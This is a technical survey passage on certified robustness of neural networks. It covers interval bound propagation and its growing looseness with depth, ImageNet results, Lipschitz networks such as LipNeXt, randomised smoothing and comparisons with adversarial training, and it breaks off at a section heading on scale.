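IBP encloses the possible values in an upright box after every layer, and each new box can be looser than the last. Suppose the values of two neurons fill a square, and each layer rotates the square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. The next layer rotates this wider box, so the width grows by a factor of 1.41 again. After eight layers, the true square has rotated back to where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

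Mao and colleagues calculated this loss for linear networks with random initial weights. Propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box divided by the width of IBP's box, is about √(π/(2n)) for two layers with n neurons between them. For L layers, it is at most this value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, where n is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With 500 neurons per layer, the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the smallest box after two layers, at least about 320 times after four and at least about 5,700 times after six.

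Doubling the width of a two-layer network therefore makes the box only 1.41 times looser, while adding two layers can make it many times looser. Smaller initial weights can stop the bounds from exploding, as in Shi and colleagues' initialisation, but they don't make the bounds more accurate relative to the true range, because they shrink the smallest box and IBP's box by the same factor.

Training has to undo this loss, and doing so gets harder with depth. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, whereas in ordinary training extra layers usually help a network fit its data. Networks with more than seven layers also had tighter bounds, which suggests that training had restricted them more.

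A test of PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, supports the same conclusion. Trained by De Palma with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 74.0% standard accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the seven-layer CNN7. With adversarial training on TinyImageNet, the deeper network did better, at 50.9% against 47.2%. The two comparisons use different datasets, and De Palma carried most of the CC-Dist settings over from CNN7, so better tuning might narrow the gap on CIFAR-10.

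### What extra width adds

Mao and colleagues also trained versions of CNN7 with between half and 16 times the usual width. The share of training images that intervals could certify rose with each increase in width, though by less each time.

On test images, making a network two or four times as wide as usual raised certified accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points in ten of eleven comparisons. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.2% to 34.0%, although the paper's text describes an improvement in every setting. Mao and colleagues argue that gains of this size match several years of progress in training methods. But doubling the width of neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, and wider networks can be harder to verify. In Kaulen's benchmark, the wide CNN7 at 2/255 had more than twice as many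 undecided images as the standard one.

A theorem by Mao and colleagues helps explain why boxes need wide layers. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so in principle a narrow layer can preserve everything that distinguishes one image from another, but it can't preserve a box. The theorem concerns a linear network that compresses its input to k numbers, using k random directions, and then reconstructs it, where the input has far more than k values. The network returns points in the subspace spanned by those directions unchanged, but IBP widens a box by a factor of about 0.64k. For k = 100, the IBP box is 64 times as wide as the original, while the smallest box that contains the true outputs is only eight times as wide. A layer as wide as the input can pass the box on unchanged.

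### When training provably converges

IBP training can fail even in a network that is wide enough, because gradient descent may not find good weights. In the convergence theorem mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues proved that intervals end up certifying every training image, but only under narrow assumptions. The network has one hidden layer and two classes, training changes only the hidden layer's weights, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. The theorem also requires that no two training images be multiples of each other, even after any allowed perturbation.

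The theorem also limits the radius. Among other conditions, ε must be below a constant times

δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n³),

where d is the number of input values, n is the number of training images and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The quantity λ₀ measures how well the untrained network separates the training images. Going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels multiplies d by four, which divides this limit by 32 if λ₀ stays the same. Above the limit, the proof gives no guarantee at any width.

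Wang and colleagues tested this by training one-hidden-layer networks to tell handwritten twos from fives. At radius 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most their GPU could hold. At larger radii, the networks did little better than guessing.

However, they used the full radius from the first step. Gowal and colleagues used deeper networks, raised the radius gradually, and proved 85.1% of the MNIST test digits robust at radius 0.4, which is ten times as large. The theorem gives conditions that guarantee training succeeds, but training can also succeed when they aren't met.

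### ImageNet from 2018 to 2026

Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with meaningful certified accuracy on ImageNet, using images scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. It was a residual network with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million ReLUs, about eight times as many ReLUs as their largest CIFAR-10 network. It classified 16.0% of the test images correctly, and interval bounds certified 6.1%. A complete verifier was too slow to run, but it could have proved at most 9.1% robust, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

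The table gives the results De Palma lists for later methods on the same task. The two results from 2026 are averages over six training runs.

| Training | Year | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2018 | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| SABR | 2023 | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Exp-IBP | 2023 | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| CC-IBP | 2026 | 26.4% | 13.6% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 28.6% | 14.1% |

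Certified accuracy more than doubled by 2023 but has risen by less than a percentage point in the three years since. Standard accuracy has continued to improve, gaining almost six points over those three years. CC-IBP contributed to this gain without a teacher model, after De Palma cut its weight on the interval bounds to a tenth of the earlier value.

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so 14.1% is an achievement. But even at the smallest radius in common use, the network misclassifies more than 70% of unperturbed images.

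The size of CNN7 is probably part of the problem. With adversarial training, it reached 40.3% standard accuracy on these images, while Gowal and colleagues' residual network reached 48.5% in 2018, on a smaller test set. Adversarial training can therefore benefit from a different, deeper architecture. When trained with IBP, the same residual network reached 16.0%.

Capacity may not explain the whole gap between TinyImageNet and ImageNet. ImageNet has five times as many classes, and De Palma trained the student for half as many epochs. The experiments don't separate these effects.

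### Long texts as deep networks

Some language models read one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and update an internal state at each step, so a long text creates a problem similar to that of a very deep network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies when interval bounds remain useful no matter how long the text is.

In one of their examples, the state is a pair of numbers. The step for each token rotates it by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length and adds a small disturbance that depends on ε. The true state never moves more than 4.7ε from zero, because the shrinking outweighs the disturbances. But the radius of the IBP box is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1) after t tokens, or about 23,000ε after 50.

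Mamba and minGRU, two recent architectures, avoid this rotation. Within a layer, each step multiplies every number in the state by its own factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new term. Xie and Alanwar proved that repeating such steps does not itself loosen the intervals. The intervals can still be loose, because IBP has to compute ranges for the factors and the added terms. In older designs such as the LSTM, the intervals can stay wide even when the true effect of a disturbance fades. In the trained models with these older designs, the intervals stopped being informative after a few dozen tokens.

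Xie and Alanwar also trained small models to give the right answer about a document when an attacker puts any number of copies of a block of text before it, each perturbed differently. They included the bound for this attack in the loss from the start of training. The minGRU models kept more than 80% standard accuracy in every run, and their certified accuracy was within a few points of their certified accuracy for the document alone. Mamba fell below 78% standard accuracy in two of three runs.

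These results cover one task, and the minGRU models retained no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 tokens, so an attacker may gain little by changing text from far back. The results also don't carry over to transformers, which use attention instead of step-by-step updates.

### What interval-provable networks can represent

Networks that are both accurate and easy to certify with intervals have been difficult to find, but Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that they exist, a result that Mao and colleagues cite as background. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

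Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict this. Their example has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Balls of radius 1 around neighbouring points just touch. For any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, there is a radius below 1 at which interval arithmetic fails to certify at least one of the points.

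The proof starts from the assumption that such a network exists. Its output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it is zero at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues showed that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, the IBP bounds on some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. Here the bounds would include zero on an interval strictly between −1 and 1, so IBP could not certify a ball around 0 that contains this interval and has radius below 1.

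The two theorems are compatible because Mirman and colleagues require one network to work at every radius below 1, while the theorem by Baader and colleagues provides a suitable network for any single radius r below 1. The function 1 − |x| has the right sign at all three points and stays at least 1 − r away from zero within distance r of them. At radius 0.9, a network whose bounds are within 0.05 of this function certifies all three points. A radius of 0.99 requires a closer approximation, and no single network is close enough for every radius.

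The theorem of Mirman and colleagues applies when the balls around differently labelled points almost touch. At radius 8/255, two images would have to differ by about 16 steps or less in every colour value, and photographs of different objects almost always differ by more than that in at least one value. The theorem therefore does not establish why certified accuracies are low in practice, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation.

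Mirman and colleagues' theorem on networks with one hidden layer applies at smaller radii too. It places points two units apart with alternating labels and requires outputs of exactly 1 and −1 at the points themselves. Interval bounds cannot certify any such network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of these points at radius α, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 105 points, certification therefore requires a radius below 0.02, however wide the layer is, even though a network with one hidden layer can be robust on the same points at any radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues cite work showing that two hidden layers are enough to approximate any continuous function with accurate interval bounds, so the restriction disappears with one more layer.

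Tighter relaxations can certify more with smaller networks. A network with two hidden neurons can compute 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the ball of radius r around 0, intervals allow both neurons to equal r at once, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. This is positive only for r below 0.5. The triangle relaxation bounds the neurons from above by (r + x)/2 and (r − x)/2. These sum to r for every x, so the lower bound is 1 − r, which is exact. Near −2 and 2, both neurons are stable. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies all three points at every radius below 1, which intervals can't do on any ReLU network.

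De Palma cites two theoretical studies, one on multi-neuron relaxations, as evidence that networks trained on tighter relaxations can represent more. In practice, tighter relaxations have not yet produced better networks at large radii, as the training experiments with CROWN showed.

### The stall at 8/255

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen only from 35.0% for IBP in 2021 to 35.8% for AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. Adding a teacher to SABR and MTL-IBP left their certified accuracy almost unchanged. SortNet, which isn't a standard ReLU network, reached 40.4% certified accuracy with about the same standard accuracy as CC-Dist.

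SortNet's result shows that a higher certified accuracy is possible on this data. SortNet computes a continuous function whose margins are positive throughout the balls around 4,039 of the 10,000 test images. By the theorem of Baader and colleagues, some ReLU network approximates those margins closely enough for interval bounds to certify the same 4,039 images, so ReLU networks can in principle match SortNet's certified accuracy. Such a network might be far too large to build, though, and gradient descent might never find it.

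Training on bounds may still face a practical limit, or researchers may have used too little capacity, tuning or data. Moderate increases in capacity haven't helped much. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised SABR's certified accuracy by only 0.8 points, and the wider networks trained with IBP and MTL-IBP did slightly worse than the standard-width ones. Extensive tuning by Kaulen and colleagues also barely changed certified accuracy. A better verifier would add little, because few images that survive attack remain unproved.

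It is harder to tell whether more data would help. De Palma notes that extra generated images improve SortNet further, so the standard training set may be too small for certified training in general. But if ReLU networks also did poorly on their training images at this radius, a shortage of data could not be the main cause of their poor results.

A limit on what gradient descent can find with interval bounds in networks of roughly this size explains the evidence better than a lack of tuning does. Much more data, or a very different ReLU architecture, might still raise the figure.

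## Do Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing scale further?

Interval training certifies 14.1% of ImageNet images scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels. Two other approaches scale to larger networks because they don't compute bounds for each neuron. A Lipschitz network limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input. The largest has two billion parameters, compared with 138 million for the largest network in the verification competition. Randomised smoothing places no constraints on the network and derives its guarantee from the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Most results for both approaches use the ℓ2 norm, so we have to convert them before comparing them with interval training.

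### A proof from one forward pass

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its list of scores by more than L times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the resulting certificate for the ℓ2 norm:

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

Suppose L is 1 and the margin is 0.3. The smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the correct score by 0.15 and raises the rival's by 0.15, a Euclidean distance of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21. Because L is 1, the image must change by at least as much, so no change smaller than 0.21 can alter the prediction. Most papers on Lipschitz networks report results at radius 36/255, or about 0.14, so this image counts as certified. The proof takes one forward pass to compute the margin, since L is known in advance.

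Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the certified radius, since it multiplies both the margin and L by ten. The network has to learn large margins while L stays fixed. One common training loss is max(0, L√2·ε − margin), which is zero only when the margin is large enough to certify the image at radius ε.

### Why the layers should be orthogonal

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. The usual substitute is an upper bound on L, obtained by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector.

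On ordinary networks this bound is far too high, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs the bound exceeds a million, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

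An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors, so it preserves their lengths. A chain of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, and the product of their Lipschitz constants is exactly 1 at any depth. The 45-degree rotations that make interval boxes grow at every layer don't loosen this bound, because a rotated ball stays the same size. The ReLU activation is also 1-Lipschitz, but it erases all differences between negative inputs, so many Lipschitz networks instead use functions such as the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1.

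Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain orthogonal weights. The first adds a training penalty for departures from orthogonality, which leaves the weights only nearly orthogonal. The second uses a formula to turn any matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one, which is exact but adds computation to every training step. The third starts from orthogonal matrices and makes only updates that keep them orthogonal.

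### LiResNet and the residual connection

Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, made very deep ordinary networks practical, but at first they didn't help Lipschitz networks. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the bound on the Lipschitz constant. If a block computes x + g(x) and g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction where the stretching is greatest, which is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. If K is 1 and the two are always perpendicular, the block stretches vectors by at most √2. After ten such blocks, the usual bound is 1,024, while the true factor is at most 32.

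In LiResNet, the residual branch g is a single convolution, and the activation comes after the addition. The block x + g(x) is then also a single convolution, so its Lipschitz constant is easy to estimate accurately.

LiResNet also uses a different loss, EMMA, which widens the margins over all rival classes at once, whereas earlier losses widened only the margin over the closest rival. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images early in training, so widening the margin over one rival could narrow the margin over another.

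LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at radius 36/255. Hu, Zou and colleagues describe this as the first deterministic guarantee to scale to ImageNet, although in 2018 Gowal and colleagues had certified 6.1% of downscaled ImageNet images under the ℓ∞ norm.

### LipNeXt and its two billion parameters

Lipschitz networks still had fewer than 100 million parameters in most experiments, partly because of the work needed to keep the weights orthogonal. BRONet, a 2025 model, builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections but has to apply them through Fourier transforms, which use complex numbers and a lot of memory.

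Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid both the conversion formula and the convolutions. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal weight matrix X by another orthogonal matrix:

new X = X · exp(A), where A is a matrix whose transpose is −A.

In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle, so a training step turns the weights slightly without stretching them. The matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but the steps are so small that a few terms of its series are enough. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2, where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, this changes lengths by less than one part in five million. The optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch to stop such errors from building up.

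A network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions. LipNeXt instead shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, split equally between up, down, left and right, then mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The shifts don't change the norm of the values. Without them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4%.

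Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image, and reverses its signs if the entry is −1. The theorem is stated for filters of every size. It holds for filters up to about half the image's width, which covers normal use, but can fail for larger ones. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths.

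The table gives ImageNet results as standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. LiResNet++ is a later version of LiResNet, and "generated data" means extra training images from an image generator. LipNeXt's figures at the two radii come from separately trained networks.

| Model | Parameters | Generated data | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
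| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The larger LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 3.6 points higher. The lead shrinks to half a point when BRONet is trained with generated data. LipNeXt has a clearer advantage in standard accuracy. Despite its extra parameters, the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 for BRONet on the same kind of machine, because LipNeXt can train with low-precision numbers.

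Lipschitz networks keep improving as they grow, at least up to the sizes tested. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson doubled the width of a 32-layer network twice, quadrupling its parameters each time. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%. Among networks with one billion parameters, those with 32 layers worked best. By contrast, widening CNN7 rarely improved interval training by more than a point.

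Robust networks may have to be large for theoretical reasons. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth function fitted to data may need d times as many parameters as one that isn't smooth, where d is the number of input values.

### What generated images add

On small datasets, larger Lipschitz networks soon have too little training data. When LipNeXt grew from 64 million to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Researchers call this robust overfitting, because the large margins on the training images don't generalise to new ones.

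Images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures, largely fix this. With them, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 79.2% at 36/255 and 54.9% at 108/255. A 512-million-parameter version reached 81.7% and 55.8%, with 92.7% standard accuracy.

The extra generated images helped more than most changes to the architecture, raising BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. With the same images, seven earlier ways of building Lipschitz layers all scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. Comparisons between certified methods can therefore be misleading when only one of them used generated data. On ImageNet, BRONet gained less, about three points, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson didn't try generated data with LipNeXt.

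### SortNet and the ℓ∞ norm

Orthogonal layers preserve Euclidean length, so they suit ℓ2. For ℓ∞, a linear neuron is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that networks built from such neurons and ordinary activations can't handle some very simple tasks.

A classifier might have to answer "yes" if at least one of d inputs is 1, and "no" if all are 0. To be 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, a linear neuron has to share a total weight of 1 among the d inputs, so a single 1 may raise its output by only 1/d. With the threshold halfway, the certified radius is 1/(2d), or about 0.04/255 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The theorem shows that extra layers don't help. The maximum of the inputs is also 1-Lipschitz, but it rises from 0 to 1 when any input becomes 1,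 which gives a radius of 1/2.

SortNet therefore has each neuron sort its inputs and add them up with weights that shrink geometrically from the largest value to the smallest. If no input changes by more than ε, the value at each rank doesn't either, so the weighted sum is stable too. Sorting at every neuron would be slow, so training uses a random estimate of the sum that is correct on average. The certified ℓ∞ radius is half the margin.

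SortNet beats ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by 40.4% to 35.8%, but not on the other benchmarks. In the results listed in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, it certifies 56.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about eight points less than the best ReLU networks, and 18.2% on TinyImageNet, about ten points less. It is also slightly behind on both MNIST benchmarks. This may be partly because SortNet doesn't use branch and bound, which helps ReLU networks mainly at small radii.

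### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from it. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, asks the base classifier about each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before that answer can change. If every value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, then the certified ℓ2 radius is

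R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. When we know only p_A, we set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all base classifiers that are right on 99% of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Only 1% of the noisy copies fall beyond this boundary, so it must lie 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the image. If the attacker moves the image by 1.16 towards the boundary, half of the noisy copies fall beyond it and the vote is tied. Any shorter move leaves the right class with a majority.

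The proof holds for a base classifier of any size or architecture. The guarantee is also the strongest possible from these probabilities alone, because for any larger change some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, to guess the top class.
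2. Classify 10,000 or 100,000 new copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. From the count, compute a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, put it into the formula. Otherwise, give no answer.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of relying on an overestimate of p_A, which could affect about 50 of 50,000 images. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same answer, the radius is at most 3.2σ, and using ten times as many copies raises this limit only to 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, standard accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

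Certification by randomised smoothing takes far more computation than a single forward pass. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. Most papers therefore test only 100 to 1,000 images. Two methods reduce the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote over the classifier's predictions on the noisy copies, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the classifier, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

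### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead used a diffusion model to clean up each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet they used an existing diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, without training either. They ran the diffusion model for one step instead of hundreds, which was faster and gave better accuracy, probably because repeated steps add details that weren't in the original image.

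The cleaned image still contains an error, equal to the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it, multiplied by a factor that grows with σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a form of adversarial training in which the attack chooses the noise. They search for noise that leaves the cleaned image hardest for the classifier to label correctly, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) instead train one network to classify noisy images directly, by teaching it to represent an image the same way at every noise level.

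The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet by ℓ2 radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures at all four radii, but they tested only 100 images, so sampling error alone is about nine points either way. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images, and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000.

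The choice of classifier also matters. When Lei and colleagues repeated the method of Carlini and colleagues with a smaller classifier, they got 41.4% at radius 1 instead of 54.3%. The main advantage of their own network is speed. A smaller version takes six seconds to process 10,000 copies of an image, while one of the earlier diffusion methods takes 52 minutes.

Randomised smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt at radius 1. The extra data used to train Carlini and colleagues' models can't fully explain this gap, because Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images without any.

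### Converting between norms

ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures can't be compared directly, because the same number describes very different sets of changes. If each of d values changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the change can be as large as ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees robustness only up to R/√d in ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers only 0.65/255 in ℓ∞. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the same radius covers 0.09/255.

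In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε guarantees robustness only up to radius ε in ℓ2, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into one input value. A proof at 8/255 in ℓ∞ therefore doesn't establish robustness at 36/255 in ℓ2.

Some ℓ2 results can be roughly compared with interval training once converted. The table lists them beside those of the leading interval-based methods.

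| Test set | Method | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius covered | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT | – | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, generated data | 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | CC-Dist | – | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 2 | 1.3/255 | 60.0% | 29.5% |

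On CIFAR-10, smoothing matches the best interval-based method at a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius and has much higher standard accuracy. On ImageNet, it certifies about twice as many images as CC-Dist. The difference in image size doesn't explain this gap, because shrinking an image by averaging its pixels can't increase the largest change to any value. Adding this step before CC-Dist would therefore extend its guarantee to full-size images at the same radius.

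The comparison also favours smoothing because its models had extra training data and many more parameters, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Still, if we accept such certificates, interval training doesn't hold the record for proved ℓ∞ robustness at small radii.

Converting ℓ2 guarantees into ℓ∞ guarantees becomes impractical at larger radii. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on a full-size ImageNet image. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing can't give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond a radius proportional to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, whatever noise it uses. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, which partly offsets the effect of higher dimension but doesn't remove the limit.

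### What each method gives up

Lipschitz networks replace the search through cases with a restriction on every layer, so that one constant limits the network's sensitivity for all possible inputs, including those that look nothing like a photograph. *LiST* argues that fixing this constant at 1 often prevents networks from producing large margins. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while the ordinary classifier that Carlini and colleagues used reaches 88.6% with 305 million. The restriction also excludes transformers' standard attention layer, whose sensitivity grows without limit as its inputs grow. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried several Lipschitz substitutes for attention and found none competitive. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional Lipschitz networks.

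A Lipschitz certificate also can't improve with more computing time. If an image's margin is too small for the formula, the image stays unproved, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier may prove an image robust after another hour of splitting.

Randomised smoothing works with any architecture, but its guarantee covers only a vote over the network's answers on noisy copies of an image. An adversarially trained network that a verifier can't handle therefore remains unverified after smoothing. Using the guarantee means deploying the vote, and so running the network many times for each prediction. The deployed system can only estimate the winner from a limited number of copies, so it may occasionally return the wrong class or have to abstain, even on an image with a valid certificate.

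## Does adversarial or certified training resist attacks better?

Adversarial training clearly resists known attacks better. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks classify about 74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, while the highest certified accuracy is 40.4%, for SortNet. The 74% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and the 40.4% is a lower bound, so the gap alone doesn't show which network is more robust. But SortNet classifies only about 55% of unperturbed images correctly, so it couldn't reach 74% under any attack.

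### The best results on each side

Many of the leading adversarially trained networks appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to measure accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 robust networks with ordinarily trained ones.

Two of the strongest CIFAR-10 results come from very large training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with more than 300 million parameters, on 500 million images, with seven generated images for every real one. The training took over 10^21 arithmetic operations. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained ViT-L/2, a transformer of similar size, for 10,000 epochs. At the reported speed,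 and counting 50,000 images per epoch, that takes about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI processors.

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to networks after adversarial training. Before each activation function, this step replaces values close to a channel's average with the average, so small variations don't reach later layers.

The table sets these networks beside two certified ones.

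| Test set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | not reported |
| | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | not reported |
| | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% | not reported |
| | CNN7, AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | not reported |
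| ImageNet, 64 × 64, 1/255 | CNN7, CC-Dist | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

The AD-CERT network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.8% and 36.7%. We know only the upper limit for the adversarially trained networks, and complete verifiers prove almost nothing even on much smaller adversarially trained networks.

The two ImageNet rows differ in image size as well as radius, but the adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on more than three times as many images, even at a radius four times as large. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an even higher ImageNet figure, 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, for a network with a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

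### How much of the lead comes from scale

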